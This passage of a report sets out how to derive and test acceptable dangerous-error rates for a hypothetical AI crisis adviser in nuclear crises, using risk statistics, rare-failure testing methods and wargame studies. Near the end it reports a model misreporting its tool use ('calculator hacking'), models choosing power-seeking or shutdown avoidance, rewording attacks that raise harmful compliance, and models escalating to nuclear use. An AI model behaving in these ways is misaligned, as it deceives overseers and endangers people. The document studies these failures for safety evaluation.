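Banks have a similar problem, because they can learn little from an ordinary day's trading about the day that could ruin them. For years they relied on value at risk, the smallest loss in the worst 1 per cent (or some other share) of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, objected that this figure stays the same however large the losses beyond it are. They argued for expected shortfall, the average loss in those worst cases.

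| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 99% | about 95% |
| Value at risk, worst 1% of uses | 1 | 1 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of uses | about 10,000 | about 101 |
| Expected loss, all uses | about 100 | about 1 |

In this example, comparing expected losses is enough to identify the better system. Expected shortfall becomes the better measure when everyday benefits could outweigh a catastrophe in the average. Suppose System A saves staff time worth 150 on every use. Its average result is now a gain of about 50, so anyone judging by the mean would deploy it. But saved staff time can't make up for a war, and the expected shortfall, the average result over the worst 1 in 100,000 uses, is still a loss of nearly 10 million. Expected shortfall also distinguishes systems whose means are equal. A tool that lost exactly 100 on every use would have the same expected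 loss as System A, but a government could budget for it. The mean is good enough for small, frequent and reparable losses, such as the errors of two competing translation tools.

Banking supervisors have accepted the argument. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules to capture "tail risk". The version now in force, the Committee's *Internal models approach*, requires banks to average the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes and to calibrate the result to the worst 12 months in a record going back at least to 2007.

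An evaluator should copy the calibration to a bad period but not the 2.5 per cent figure. For the crisis adviser, that figure would mean the worst 25 consultations a year, nearly all of which would be ordinary errors. The evaluator should estimate the adviser's worst cases from the kind of material a crisis produces, with contradictory reports and officials who already expect an attack, rather than from a typical week's cables.

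Expected shortfall still needs data. Cirillo and Taleb point out that it is an average of all cases above a threshold, and they found that such an average comes out too low when calculated from the record alone. Banks have thousands of trading days to calculate it from, but the crisis adviser has no record of catastrophes, so any figure for their size would be a guess. It is more practical to put every catastrophe in one category and limit how often one may happen.

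### A tolerable rate for the crisis adviser

The tolerable failure rate is the highest frequency of dangerous errors that a system may have and still be acceptable for a given use. To derive it, work backwards from the catastrophe:

permitted error rate = accepted chance of catastrophe per year ÷ (consultations per year × share of dangerous errors that get past the barriers)

Suppose the government accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the crisis adviser causes a catastrophe. The staff consult it 1,000 times a year, and the barriers stop 99 per cent of its dangerous errors. The permitted rate of dangerous errors is then 0.0001 ÷ (1,000 × 0.01) = 0.00001, or one in 100,000 consultations. The false summary about the missile exercise occurs once in 10,000 consultations, which is ten times the permitted rate.

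Every number in the formula is an assumption that someone should have to defend. The annual allowance of 1 in 10,000 is a political choice. Over 50 years it adds up to a chance of about 0.5 per cent. If all nine nuclear-armed states accepted the same risk from an adviser of their own, the combined risk to the world would be about 1 in 1,100 every year. The allowance also covers only this one system, so a government with ten such systems would have to divide it among them.

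The number of consultations can change without anyone deciding to change it. If staff use the adviser twice as often, the permitted failure rate per consultation must halve to keep the yearly risk the same. Maven's user numbers doubled within nine months, so a per-use limit that seemed safe at the start could have allowed twice the yearly risk by the end.

The 99 per cent is the least reliable figure. It is based on multiplying the officer's and the minister's quiet-day failure rates in the earlier event tree. With the crisis rates, a quarter of the errors get through. Multiplying the figures also assumes that the officer is as likely to catch a dangerous error as any other, but a false summary that fits what everyone already fears is both dangerous and easy to believe.

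Finally, the formula treats every error that gets past the barriers as a catastrophe. This is deliberately harsh. The earlier event tree, which allowed for the chance that the error falls outside a crisis and for the other side's restraint, gave a much lower risk for the same adviser. The permitted rate shifts accordingly:

| Assumptions | Consultations that count per year | Errors that get past the barriers | Permitted rate |
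|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet-day barriers | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Barriers weakened by a crisis, every consultation counts | 1,000 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2,500,000 |
| Weakened barriers, only consultations during a crisis count | 20 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 50,000 |
| As above, and the other side avoids war 19 times in 20 | 20 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 2,500 |

The permitted rate varies a thousandfold across the rows, although the software is the same in each. An evaluator who wanted to approve the adviser could choose the bottom row honestly enough, but that row relies on a foreign government's restraint, which the evaluator cannot test. Counting only 20 consultations also assumes an average year, and in a real confrontation the staff might consult the adviser hundreds of times in a fortnight. One in 100,000 is a reasonable working figure, but only if a test of the people together with the system shows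 that the barriers remain 99 per cent effective under pressure. Working out how many trials it would take to demonstrate even that rate for the software is a separate problem, and it is harder than it looks.

### Limits in other fields

Aviation regulators worked out their best-known limit in much the same way. Large airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours, came from failures of the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed that each aircraft had about a hundred possible failures that could destroy it, so they limited each one to one in a billion flight hours. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, each such failure then has about a 1 in 330,000 chance of happening per year. A minister might fairly ask why the allowance for the crisis adviser is more than 30 times looser, when a crash kills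 hundreds of people and a nuclear war could kill millions.

In 1968, the Pentagon official Carl Walske set numerical limits on the chance that a nuclear weapon detonates by accident. In normal storage and handling, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, it must not exceed one in a million. These limits cover only accidental detonation, so a government could meet them and still fire a weapon on purpose because it believed a false report.

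Under MIL-STD-882E, the American military's standard for system safety, engineers assess hardware risks by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. Software doesn't wear out, so it has no record of broken parts from which to calculate a probability. Engineers instead assign it a level of rigour, meaning how thoroughly they must analyse and test it, based on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. Software that only informs an operator needs less rigour than software that acts on its own.

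That fits the crisis adviser badly. Its advisory role would lower the rigour required, even though an adviser that never controls a weapon can still contribute to a war. The standard's highest severity category starts at a single death, so it treats a crash and a nuclear exchange as equally severe. The reason for avoiding probabilities is also weaker for a language model than for conventional software. A language model's answers vary partly by chance, so an evaluator can put the same question to it thousands of times and count the failures. Reading its billions of numerical settings line by line, as engineers would read ordinary code, would reveal very little.

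Industrial engineers rate protective devices on a scale of safety integrity levels. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), from the AI Now Institute, reproduces the scale. A device at the highest level may fail on between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of the occasions when it is needed. The adviser's permitted rate of 1 in 100,000 would be at the strict end of that level. But the actual protective devices here are the adviser's barriers, and a failure rate of 1 in 100 would put them on the border between the two lowest levels. The calculation therefore depends on excellent reliability from a language model and fairly modest reliability from the people checking it, and both may fall short in a crisis.

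Khlaaf and West argue that AI policy is weakening safety limits of this kind. They say regulators, elected representatives and experts set the limits for nuclear power and other dangerous technologies through long public deliberation, even during the Cold War. No such body has set limits for AI, so developers have set their own and justified the haste by a race with China. Khlaaf and West say developers have also changed the meaning of terms borrowed from safety engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, and it shows that the system meets a limit someone else has set. They complain that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set the limit itself, and that other companies promise their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number. In an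 earlier post, the AI Now Institute adds that corporate and military secrecy prevents outsiders from checking, and concludes that the evidence favours a moratorium on military uses of AI until better assurance exists.

The criticism of undefined promises is sound, and a derivation like the one above partly answers it because anyone can see which number to dispute. The claim that limits are being weakened is less convincing, because military software often had no numerical limit in the first place, as MIL-STD-882E shows. It is more accurate to say that governments are buying systems for consequential work without having set any limit.

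Khlaaf and West also draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy the technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk. By that rule, an evaluator should calculate what each limit would require of the adviser and leave the choice of limit to people whom voters can remove. For nuclear power, Starr himself proposed an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on each person's yearly risk of death, roughly the risk of routine living. The adviser's allowance is also 1 in 10,000 a year, but it applies to the chance of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of the population, the adviser would add only 1 in 100,000 to each citizen's yearly risk of death, well within Starr's bound. A system can therefore meet a limit on individual risk while the country runs a real chance of losing millions of people at once, so for this kind of system the limit has to apply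 to the chance of the catastrophe itself.

### Comparing the adviser with human staff

The main objection to this is that it holds the adviser to a near-perfect standard, when the people who write the summaries now also make dangerous mistakes. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, is sceptical about using AI in decisions to go to war, but calls the human record dismal. Governments have fought out of revenge and fear, and have routinely overestimated their chances of winning. In 2022, Russian and Western experts alike widely expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. Software has no grievances of its own, and Renic accepts that it might be immune to groupthink.

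Estimates of the existing risk can strengthen this objection. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia was 0.9 per cent a year, 90 times the risk the adviser is allowed to add. If that estimate is about right, an adviser that reduced the existing risk by little more than 1 per cent would offset its whole allowance. Refusing one that reduced it further would make everyone less safe.

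Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a yardstick because AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures. That seems more a reason to compare carefully than a reason not to compare. A reviewing officer has years of practice at spotting a tired colleague's slips, but far less at noticing that a fluent paragraph has mistakenly merged two reports. Renic makes a similar point, that AI may sometimes be as unreliable as people while its errors are harder to find and correct. If an AI adviser makes fewer errors than a human one but the officer catches a smaller share of them, the number left uncaught could be higher or lower.

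A more accurate system can also cause more dangerous errors if people use it more. Suppose officers working alone write 200 summaries a year and make a dangerous error in one out of 5,000, or an average of 0.04 a year. The adviser makes a dangerous error in one out of 10,000, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as twice as reliable as a human. But because it is quick and always available, the staff now ask for 1,000 summaries a year, which gives an average of 0.1 dangerous errors, two and a half times as many as before.

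The fair comparison is therefore between the whole process with the adviser and the whole process without it, over a full year that includes a crisis. This requires knowing how often staff officers misdescribe a report badly enough to help start a war, and Renic provides historical cases, not error rates. The rate would be hard to measure, because if officers made one such error in 5,000 summaries, a staff that writes 200 a year would make one every 25 years on average. Showing that the adviser is safer than people takes as much evidence as showing that it is safe.

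A government should be willing to exceed its risk limit if good measurements show that an AI adviser makes catastrophe less likely. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and the staff run a 1 in 2,000 chance alone but a 1 in 4,000 chance with the adviser. Refusing the adviser for missing the limit would keep the larger risk. Without such measurements, the limit should stand, because the argument that people make mistakes too could excuse any error rate.

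## Working out how much testing is enough

The working limit for the crisis adviser is one dangerous error in 100,000 consultations. To check it, an evaluator can put n cases to the adviser and count the dangerous errors. The simplest result to analyse is a clean one, with no errors at all. Suppose the true error rate is p and the cases are independent trials, meaning that the result of one is not tied to the results of the others. The chance of a clean test is then

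(1 − p)^n

A clean test is weak evidence if a dangerous system would often pass it too. Statisticians usually call a result surprising when it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening, so the evaluator looks for the error rate at which a clean test would have exactly that chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

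p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n trials without an error, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and a limit of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A crisis staff that consulted the system 1,000 times a year would need 300 years to supply that many.

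Under this rule, even systems safer than the limit will often fail. An adviser with a true error rate of one in 200,000 is twice as safe as required, but it would get through 300,000 trials without an error only 22 per cent of the time. At one in a million, it would pass 74 per cent of the time. An evaluator who expects an occasional error can plan a longer test, since about 474,000 trials with one error support the same limit. The invented adviser, with its one false summary in 10,000 consultations, would make about 30 such errors in 300,000 trials and would almost never pass.

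### Why engineers do not rely on testing alone

This arithmetic first became a problem in aviation, where regulators limit some failures to one in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

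Engineers had hoped to do better by fixing each bug as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

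Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. For an observer with no prior opinion, software that has run for T hours without failing has a T ÷ (T + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. An even chance of running for another billion hours therefore requires a billion hours without failure. By the same formula, 300,000 trials without a dangerous error would give the crisis adviser a 97 per cent chance of getting through the next 10,000 consultations, about a decade of use, without one. An observer can be as confident after a shorter test only by starting with a strong belief that the software is reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini found little evidence in the history of software to justify such beliefs.

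The best-known modern version concerns self-driving cars. American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a car would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on what the tester wants to show. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes many more miles than showing that it is about as safe. By a rough calculation, a car that is 20 per cent safer would need about 5 billion miles, because the tester has to distinguish about 43 deaths from the 54 that human drivers would cause.

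A language model avoids part of this problem because it can be tested much faster than it is used. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can be run quickly in a test. In their example, a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per test would need only about 16 months of testing to reach aviation levels. The crisis adviser gets about three questions a day. If it takes ten seconds to answer each one, one copy could work through 300,000 cases in 35 days, and 50 copies could do it in under a day. It is much harder to find 300,000 cases that are really independent, and to recognise a dangerous answer among them, than to run the tests.

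### What counts as a trial

Suppose the evaluator runs the adviser 1,000 times on each of 300 crisis scenarios, giving 300,000 answers that vary from run to run. Suppose also that the adviser makes dangerous errors in only one kind of situation, such as when two military exercises are announced on the same day. One scenario in 1,000 is of this kind, and the adviser makes a dangerous error in a tenth of its answers to it. Its overall error rate is then one in 10,000, ten times the limit. The chance that none of the 300 scenarios is of this kind is 0.999^300, or 74 per cent, and in that case the test finds no dangerous errors. A test with 300,000 different scenarios, each run once, would have found about 30.

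Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If a test has N runs in total and m runs per scenario, then

effective number of trials = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r measures how closely the results within a scenario go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. In the example r is about 0.1, so the 300,000 runs are worth about 3,000 independent trials. If the adviser always failed on some scenarios and never on others, r would be 1 and the runs would be worth only 300.

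A small change of wording can create a new case that needs its own testing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had one model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without changing their meaning, and estimated how often other models would comply. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the open model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering harmfully. When the wording was changed to spreading xenophobic beliefs "most potently", the chance was 19 per cent. Someone who had run the original wording 100,000 times would probably have seen no harmful answers.

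An evaluator therefore needs many situations, each described in its own words, with as few runs of each as possible. People cannot write 300,000 scenarios, so a model would have to write most of them, which would bring back some of the dependence between tests. If the model works from 300 outlines, or always describes a crisis in the same tidy prose, the effective number of scenarios may be closer to 300 than to 300,000. The evaluator can check for this by grouping the scenarios by outline and seeing whether errors cluster within the groups. This works only if there are errors, so the evaluator should also count lesser mistakes, such as a wrong place name or an omitted "possibly".

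Someone also has to mark the answers. An officer who spent two minutes on each of 300,000 would need 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Evaluators usually give the job to another model, which will miss some errors. If it misses three dangerous answers in ten, the test needs about 430,000 trials to support the same limit. If it misreads the same reports as the adviser, it will pass most of the dangerous answers, and a clean result will give almost no evidence of safety. An evaluator can estimate how many dangerous answers the judging model misses by adding known dangerous summaries to the test and counting how many it finds. Looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts had moved to the software that runs a test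 and the method for telling right answers from wrong ones.

The count of failure-free tests starts again whenever the system changes. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures after the repair can show that it hasn't. This applies even more to a new version of a language model, which changes far more than a repair does.

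The evaluator has to test an adviser and a separate checking program together because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are hard for both programs. Testing them separately and multiplying their failure rates can greatly understate how often both fail. If each fails once in 1,000 cases, 3,000 clean trials of each would seem to support a joint failure rate of one in a million. But suppose that 1 per cent of reports are hard, and that each program fails on one in ten of those, independently of the other, and never on the rest. Each still fails once in 1,000 cases overall, but both fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times more often than the multiplication suggests.

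### Making failures common on purpose

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by drawing from a source in which failures are frequent, and then counting each failure for less. Opinion pollsters do something similar when they interview ten times too many people from a small region and give each of them a tenth of a vote. Statisticians call the failure-prone source the proposal. For k answers drawn from it, the formula is

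estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ k) × sum of [h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)]

Here x is an answer, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is dangerous and 0 if it is not. The real system would produce x with probability p(x), and the proposal produces it with probability q(x). The answer's weight is p(x) ÷ q(x). An answer that the proposal makes 100,000 times more likely has a weight of 1/100,000. This weight cancels out the extra frequency, so the estimate is correct on average.

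Suppose that 10 per cent of the answers from a proposal are dangerous and that each has a weight of 1 in 100,000. From 1,000 draws, the evaluator gets about 100 dangerous answers. The estimate is 100 × 0.00001 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million, and chance variation would typically move it by about 10 per cent. The evaluator would need about 100 million draws from the real system to see 100 dangerous answers.

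The difficulty is finding a good proposal. Angell and colleagues made one from the model under test. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and they took the average difference between those numbers for harmful and harmless examples. Adding that difference while the model answers makes harmful answers much more common. Extreme weights make the estimate unstable, so they then brought the altered model closer to the original, either by blending the two or by letting the altered one write only the opening words. They chose the settings that gave the steadiest estimates on a tenth of the requests, then sampled answers, had another model judge them, and applied the weights.

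They tried this on five small open models and 313 harmful requests. The estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. A single answer to each request revealed little. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer, but with 74 per cent at least once when they asked each one 10,000 times.

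The agreement covers only rates that ordinary sampling could also measure. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 samples per request, so they could not confirm those far below one in 10,000, some of which were as low as five in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a ministry that rents a commercial model seldom has, although the vendor could run the procedure for it. A proposal can reveal only the failures it tends to produce. If an evaluator alters the adviser to exaggerate threats, but its real weakness is merging two reports, the estimate will probably be too low and the data will not show the error.

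An evaluator can also apply the idea to the cases instead of the answers, without any access to the model. If crises accounted for one consultation in 50, as before, and dangerous errors happened only in crises, the evaluator could test crisis cases alone and give each a weight of 1 in 50. Six thousand clean trials would show an error rate below one in 2,000 in a crisis, and therefore below one in 100,000 overall. This takes far fewer trials than testing all kinds of cases, but the weight is a guess about how often crises will occur. In a year when half of the consultations took place during a crisis, the same result would only show an overall error rate below one in 4,000, which is 25 times the limit.

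### Reaching rare failures in steps

Another method needs only the model's answers, so an evaluator could use it on a commercial system. It breaks a rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. If a tenth of cases are bad, a tenth of those are very bad, and a tenth of the very bad ones are dangerous, then the rate of dangerous cases is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The evaluator never has to measure anything rarer than one in ten.

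Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues put this into practice in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). They generate 1,000 prompts by a fixed random recipe and score how severe each answer is. They keep the worst 100 and change them slightly at random, accepting a change only if the answer stays at least as severe as the threshold, until they have 1,000 cases at that level. Then they take the worst 100 of those and repeat. For one model, Qwen3-14B, the failure they measured was repeating itself almost endlessly. After three rounds, 41 per cent of the cases failed in this way, so the estimated failure rate was 0.1³ × 0.41, or about one in 2,400, using 3,700 prompts in total.

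Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models for endless repetition and for answers longer than 20,000 tokens. They also tested two commercial models for overlong answers. GPT-5.4 exceeded 20,000 tokens on about 1.3 per cent of the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a high level of reasoning, did so on about one in 3,000. The researchers' average estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where they compared the two. However, the prompts were strings of randomly chosen tokens, and generating them differently changed some estimates by a factor of up to a hundred. The researchers present the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions and warn against reading them as frequencies in real use.

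The crisis adviser would also need a severity scale that leads step by step to the dangerous error. Exaggeration might provide one, with the adviser describing an exercise first as large, then as unusual, then as preparation for attack. But an adviser that merges two reports may jump straight from a correct summary to a catastrophic one, leaving the method no intermediate errors to work from. Littlewood and Strigini thought such jumps typical of software, which fails on particular combinations of circumstances and seldom because some measurable strain has become too great. Language models are somewhat more graded in their behavior than the software they had in mind, but nobody has shown this for errors like the adviser's.

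### Forecasting from the highest scores

Flood engineers often have to plan for a river level higher than any on record. They use a branch of statistics called extreme value theory to extend the pattern in how the highest recorded levels are spaced. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies the same method to language models. The first step is to measure, for each test query, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is useful even when the behaviour never appears in testing, because it distinguishes a query with a p of one in 10,000 from a safer one with a p of one in a billion.

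Jones and colleagues then convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and rank the scores. Among the highest, the score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of how rare the query is. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use. A straight line on this scale means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

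Suppose an evaluator gives the crisis adviser 1,000 scenarios and finds that the worst one in 100 has at least a one in a million chance of a false attack warning, and the worst one in 1,000 has at least a one in 10,000 chance. From the first figure to the second, −ln p falls by a third. Extending the line gives:

| Worst scenario among | −ln p | Chance of a false warning in that scenario |
|---|---|---|
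| 100 (tested) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

The test would almost certainly have produced no false warnings, but according to the forecast, the worst of 100,000 scenarios would produce one about once in 60 attempts.

To test such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making it. They used as few as 100 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the true values. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time,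 while those from a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores were too low 72 per cent of the time. Errors were smaller when they forecast whether models set up as assistants for ordinary fields such as sales or medicine, with various personalities, would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down in multiple-choice questions.

In the crisis adviser example, the invented system that breaks the limit exceeds it by only a factor of ten. Measuring p is also difficult. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass, but a false summary can be worded in countless ways. Angell and colleagues propose their importance sampling as a way to measure p for any wording with less computation.

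Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious weakness using real conversations. They took prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of chats and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

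A forecast of this kind can fail when real use includes a rare type of input that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum studied this with a game in which users try to extract a secret password from a model. Specially engineered attacks make up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of containing none, while 891 prompts in use have a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line fitted to it describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully cannot make up for the missing attacks.

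They propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test group and a large group that stands in for real use. They use results from the test group to forecast results in the larger group, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. This reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in a navigation task where a few rare layouts are full of traps. A gentler version that barely alters the model reduced it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts.

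The method needs a safeguard because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without one, on a single fixed split, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. Their main version therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise a risk score. They have tried it on models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Even if training makes forecasts accurate for the types of prompt it uses, they may still be wrong for new types.

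### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI addresses the problem of realistic inputs most directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent conversations between users and an existing model, delete the last answer, and have the new model write its own. A grading model then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool, and the share of bad answers is the forecast. After release, they measure the share again in real traffic and compare it with the forecast. They did this for four releases in the GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations. Replayed conversations also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

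OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its typical forecast of how often a model would misbehave after release was off by a factor of 1.5. Where a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92 per cent of the cases that OpenAI's older test of deliberately difficult prompts also covered, compared with 54 per cent for the older test. For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model did about as well overall.

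The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. They trace most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers can fix. But the error is also a reason for caution about forecasts that cannot yet be compared with real use, since OpenAI discovered it only after the release.

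OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends separate work on rarer dangers. The developer of a chatbot with a billion users could measure rarer events by replaying more messages. That isn't possible for the crisis adviser, because five years of its records would contain only 5,000 consultations. If the evaluator replayed them all and found no error, the rule of three would give a bound of about one in 1,700, which is 60 times looser than the limit. Replaying each consultation many times would mostly repeat the same cases. Evaluators without private records can use public chats, as Williams and colleagues did with conversations from 2023 and 2024, but their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. There is no public collection of questions from crisis staffs.

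### When real inputs differ from the test

All of these methods assume that the test inputs resemble the real ones, or that the evaluator knows how they differ and can correct for it. More trials cannot make up for a failure of that assumption. Let u be the share of real consultations that are unlike anything in the test, and let f be the unknown error rate on them. Even if the test shows that the adviser almost never fails on familiar cases, its overall error rate is at least

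u × f

If one consultation in 100 is unfamiliar and the adviser makes a dangerous error in one in 100 of those, the overall rate is one in 10,000, ten times the limit. That rate would be the same after 300,000 clean trials of familiar cases or 300 million. To rely on the test alone, the evaluator would have to show that at most one real consultation in 100,000 is unfamiliar, which is as hard to establish as the error rate itself.

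Inputs change even in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more between weeks for the same model than between one model and the next, although changes to the standing instructions may account for some of this. They list world events among the causes of changes in what people ask. A crisis changes everything the adviser receives at once. Reports arrive faster, sources that normally agree go silent, and officials ask leading questions such as how soon the attack will come. The evaluator can invent such material but has few real examples to compare it with, because confrontations between nuclear powers are rare and the next one may involve weapons, sensors and governments that did not exist during the last.

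Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that this problem is worse for rare errors. Two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, once the number of uses is large enough. A crisis exercise that experts find realistic, and that matches past crises on every average the evaluator can calculate, may therefore mislead the evaluator about the one error in 100,000 that matters.

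Besides sending unfamiliar inputs, a hostile government can search for ones that cause errors. Suppose one wording in 10 million makes the adviser falsely report a launch. An evaluator drawing wordings at random would correctly estimate the rate at one in 10 million and approve the system. An opponent who found that wording and planted it in an intercepted message could produce the error every time. The search need not be long, since Phi-4's jump from one in a million to 19 per cent came from the worst of 25 rewordings, written by a model that was only asked to paraphrase. Jones and colleagues limited their forecasts to attackers who do not adapt to the model, and acknowledge that real attackers may.

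An evaluator can still learn something about deliberate attacks by hiring people to attempt them. If a skilled team with full access fails for a month to make the adviser report a false launch, an opponent with less access will probably need more than a month. This test measures the effort an attack takes, which cannot be converted into errors per 100,000 consultations. The evaluator can report that effort alongside the error rate for undisturbed cases of the tested kind, but cannot combine them into one number for the adviser's safety in a crisis.

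## Testing models in simulated crises

An evaluator needs crises to measure how often the crisis adviser gives dangerous advice. Real ones are rare and mostly secret, so researchers write their own. In the simplest kind of test, the model reads a short scenario and picks one of several listed options. Researchers also run wargames, which are simulated conflicts where models play the countries and choose actions over several turns.

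Researchers can ask a model thousands of single questions, changing one detail, such as the country it advises, to see whether the answer changes. But a single question cannot show what the model does after its first move has failed or the other side has hit back, and that is how a crisis becomes a war. A wargame can show this, but each turn depends on the turns before it, so a game of 40 turns is statistically closer to one trial than to 40. The designer's rules also affect the results, because a model can choose only from the actions on offer and will probably favour whatever the game rewards.

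The crisis adviser drafts options for officers and does not choose between them, so neither test matches its role exactly. But a model that repeatedly chooses force in tests will probably also propose force in its drafts.

### The first studies

Two of the later studies in this section reuse a wargame that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the setup. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each action earned a score, from −2 for actions such as disarming to 60 for nuclear use. Rivera and colleagues tested five models and ran each simulation ten times. Every model escalated early on,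 and none de-escalated over a whole game. Escalation came in sudden jumps that followed no reliable pattern and, in rare cases, ended in nuclear use.

Of the five models tested, GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one whose developer had not trained it on human ratings of its answers. An evaluator should therefore ask how much of that training remains in a vendor's military version of a model.

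In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had models and national-security experts play the same wargame, a clash between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. This is the only study in this section with human answers for comparison.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) compares seven models on a fixed set of questions about escalation, intervention abroad, cooperation and alliances. Its 66,473 questions come from 400 scenarios with different countries swapped in. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and a small Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Models often gave Russia and China less escalatory advice than the United States and Britain. Developers have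 since replaced all seven models, so the method is now more useful than the rankings.

### Payne's nuclear wargames

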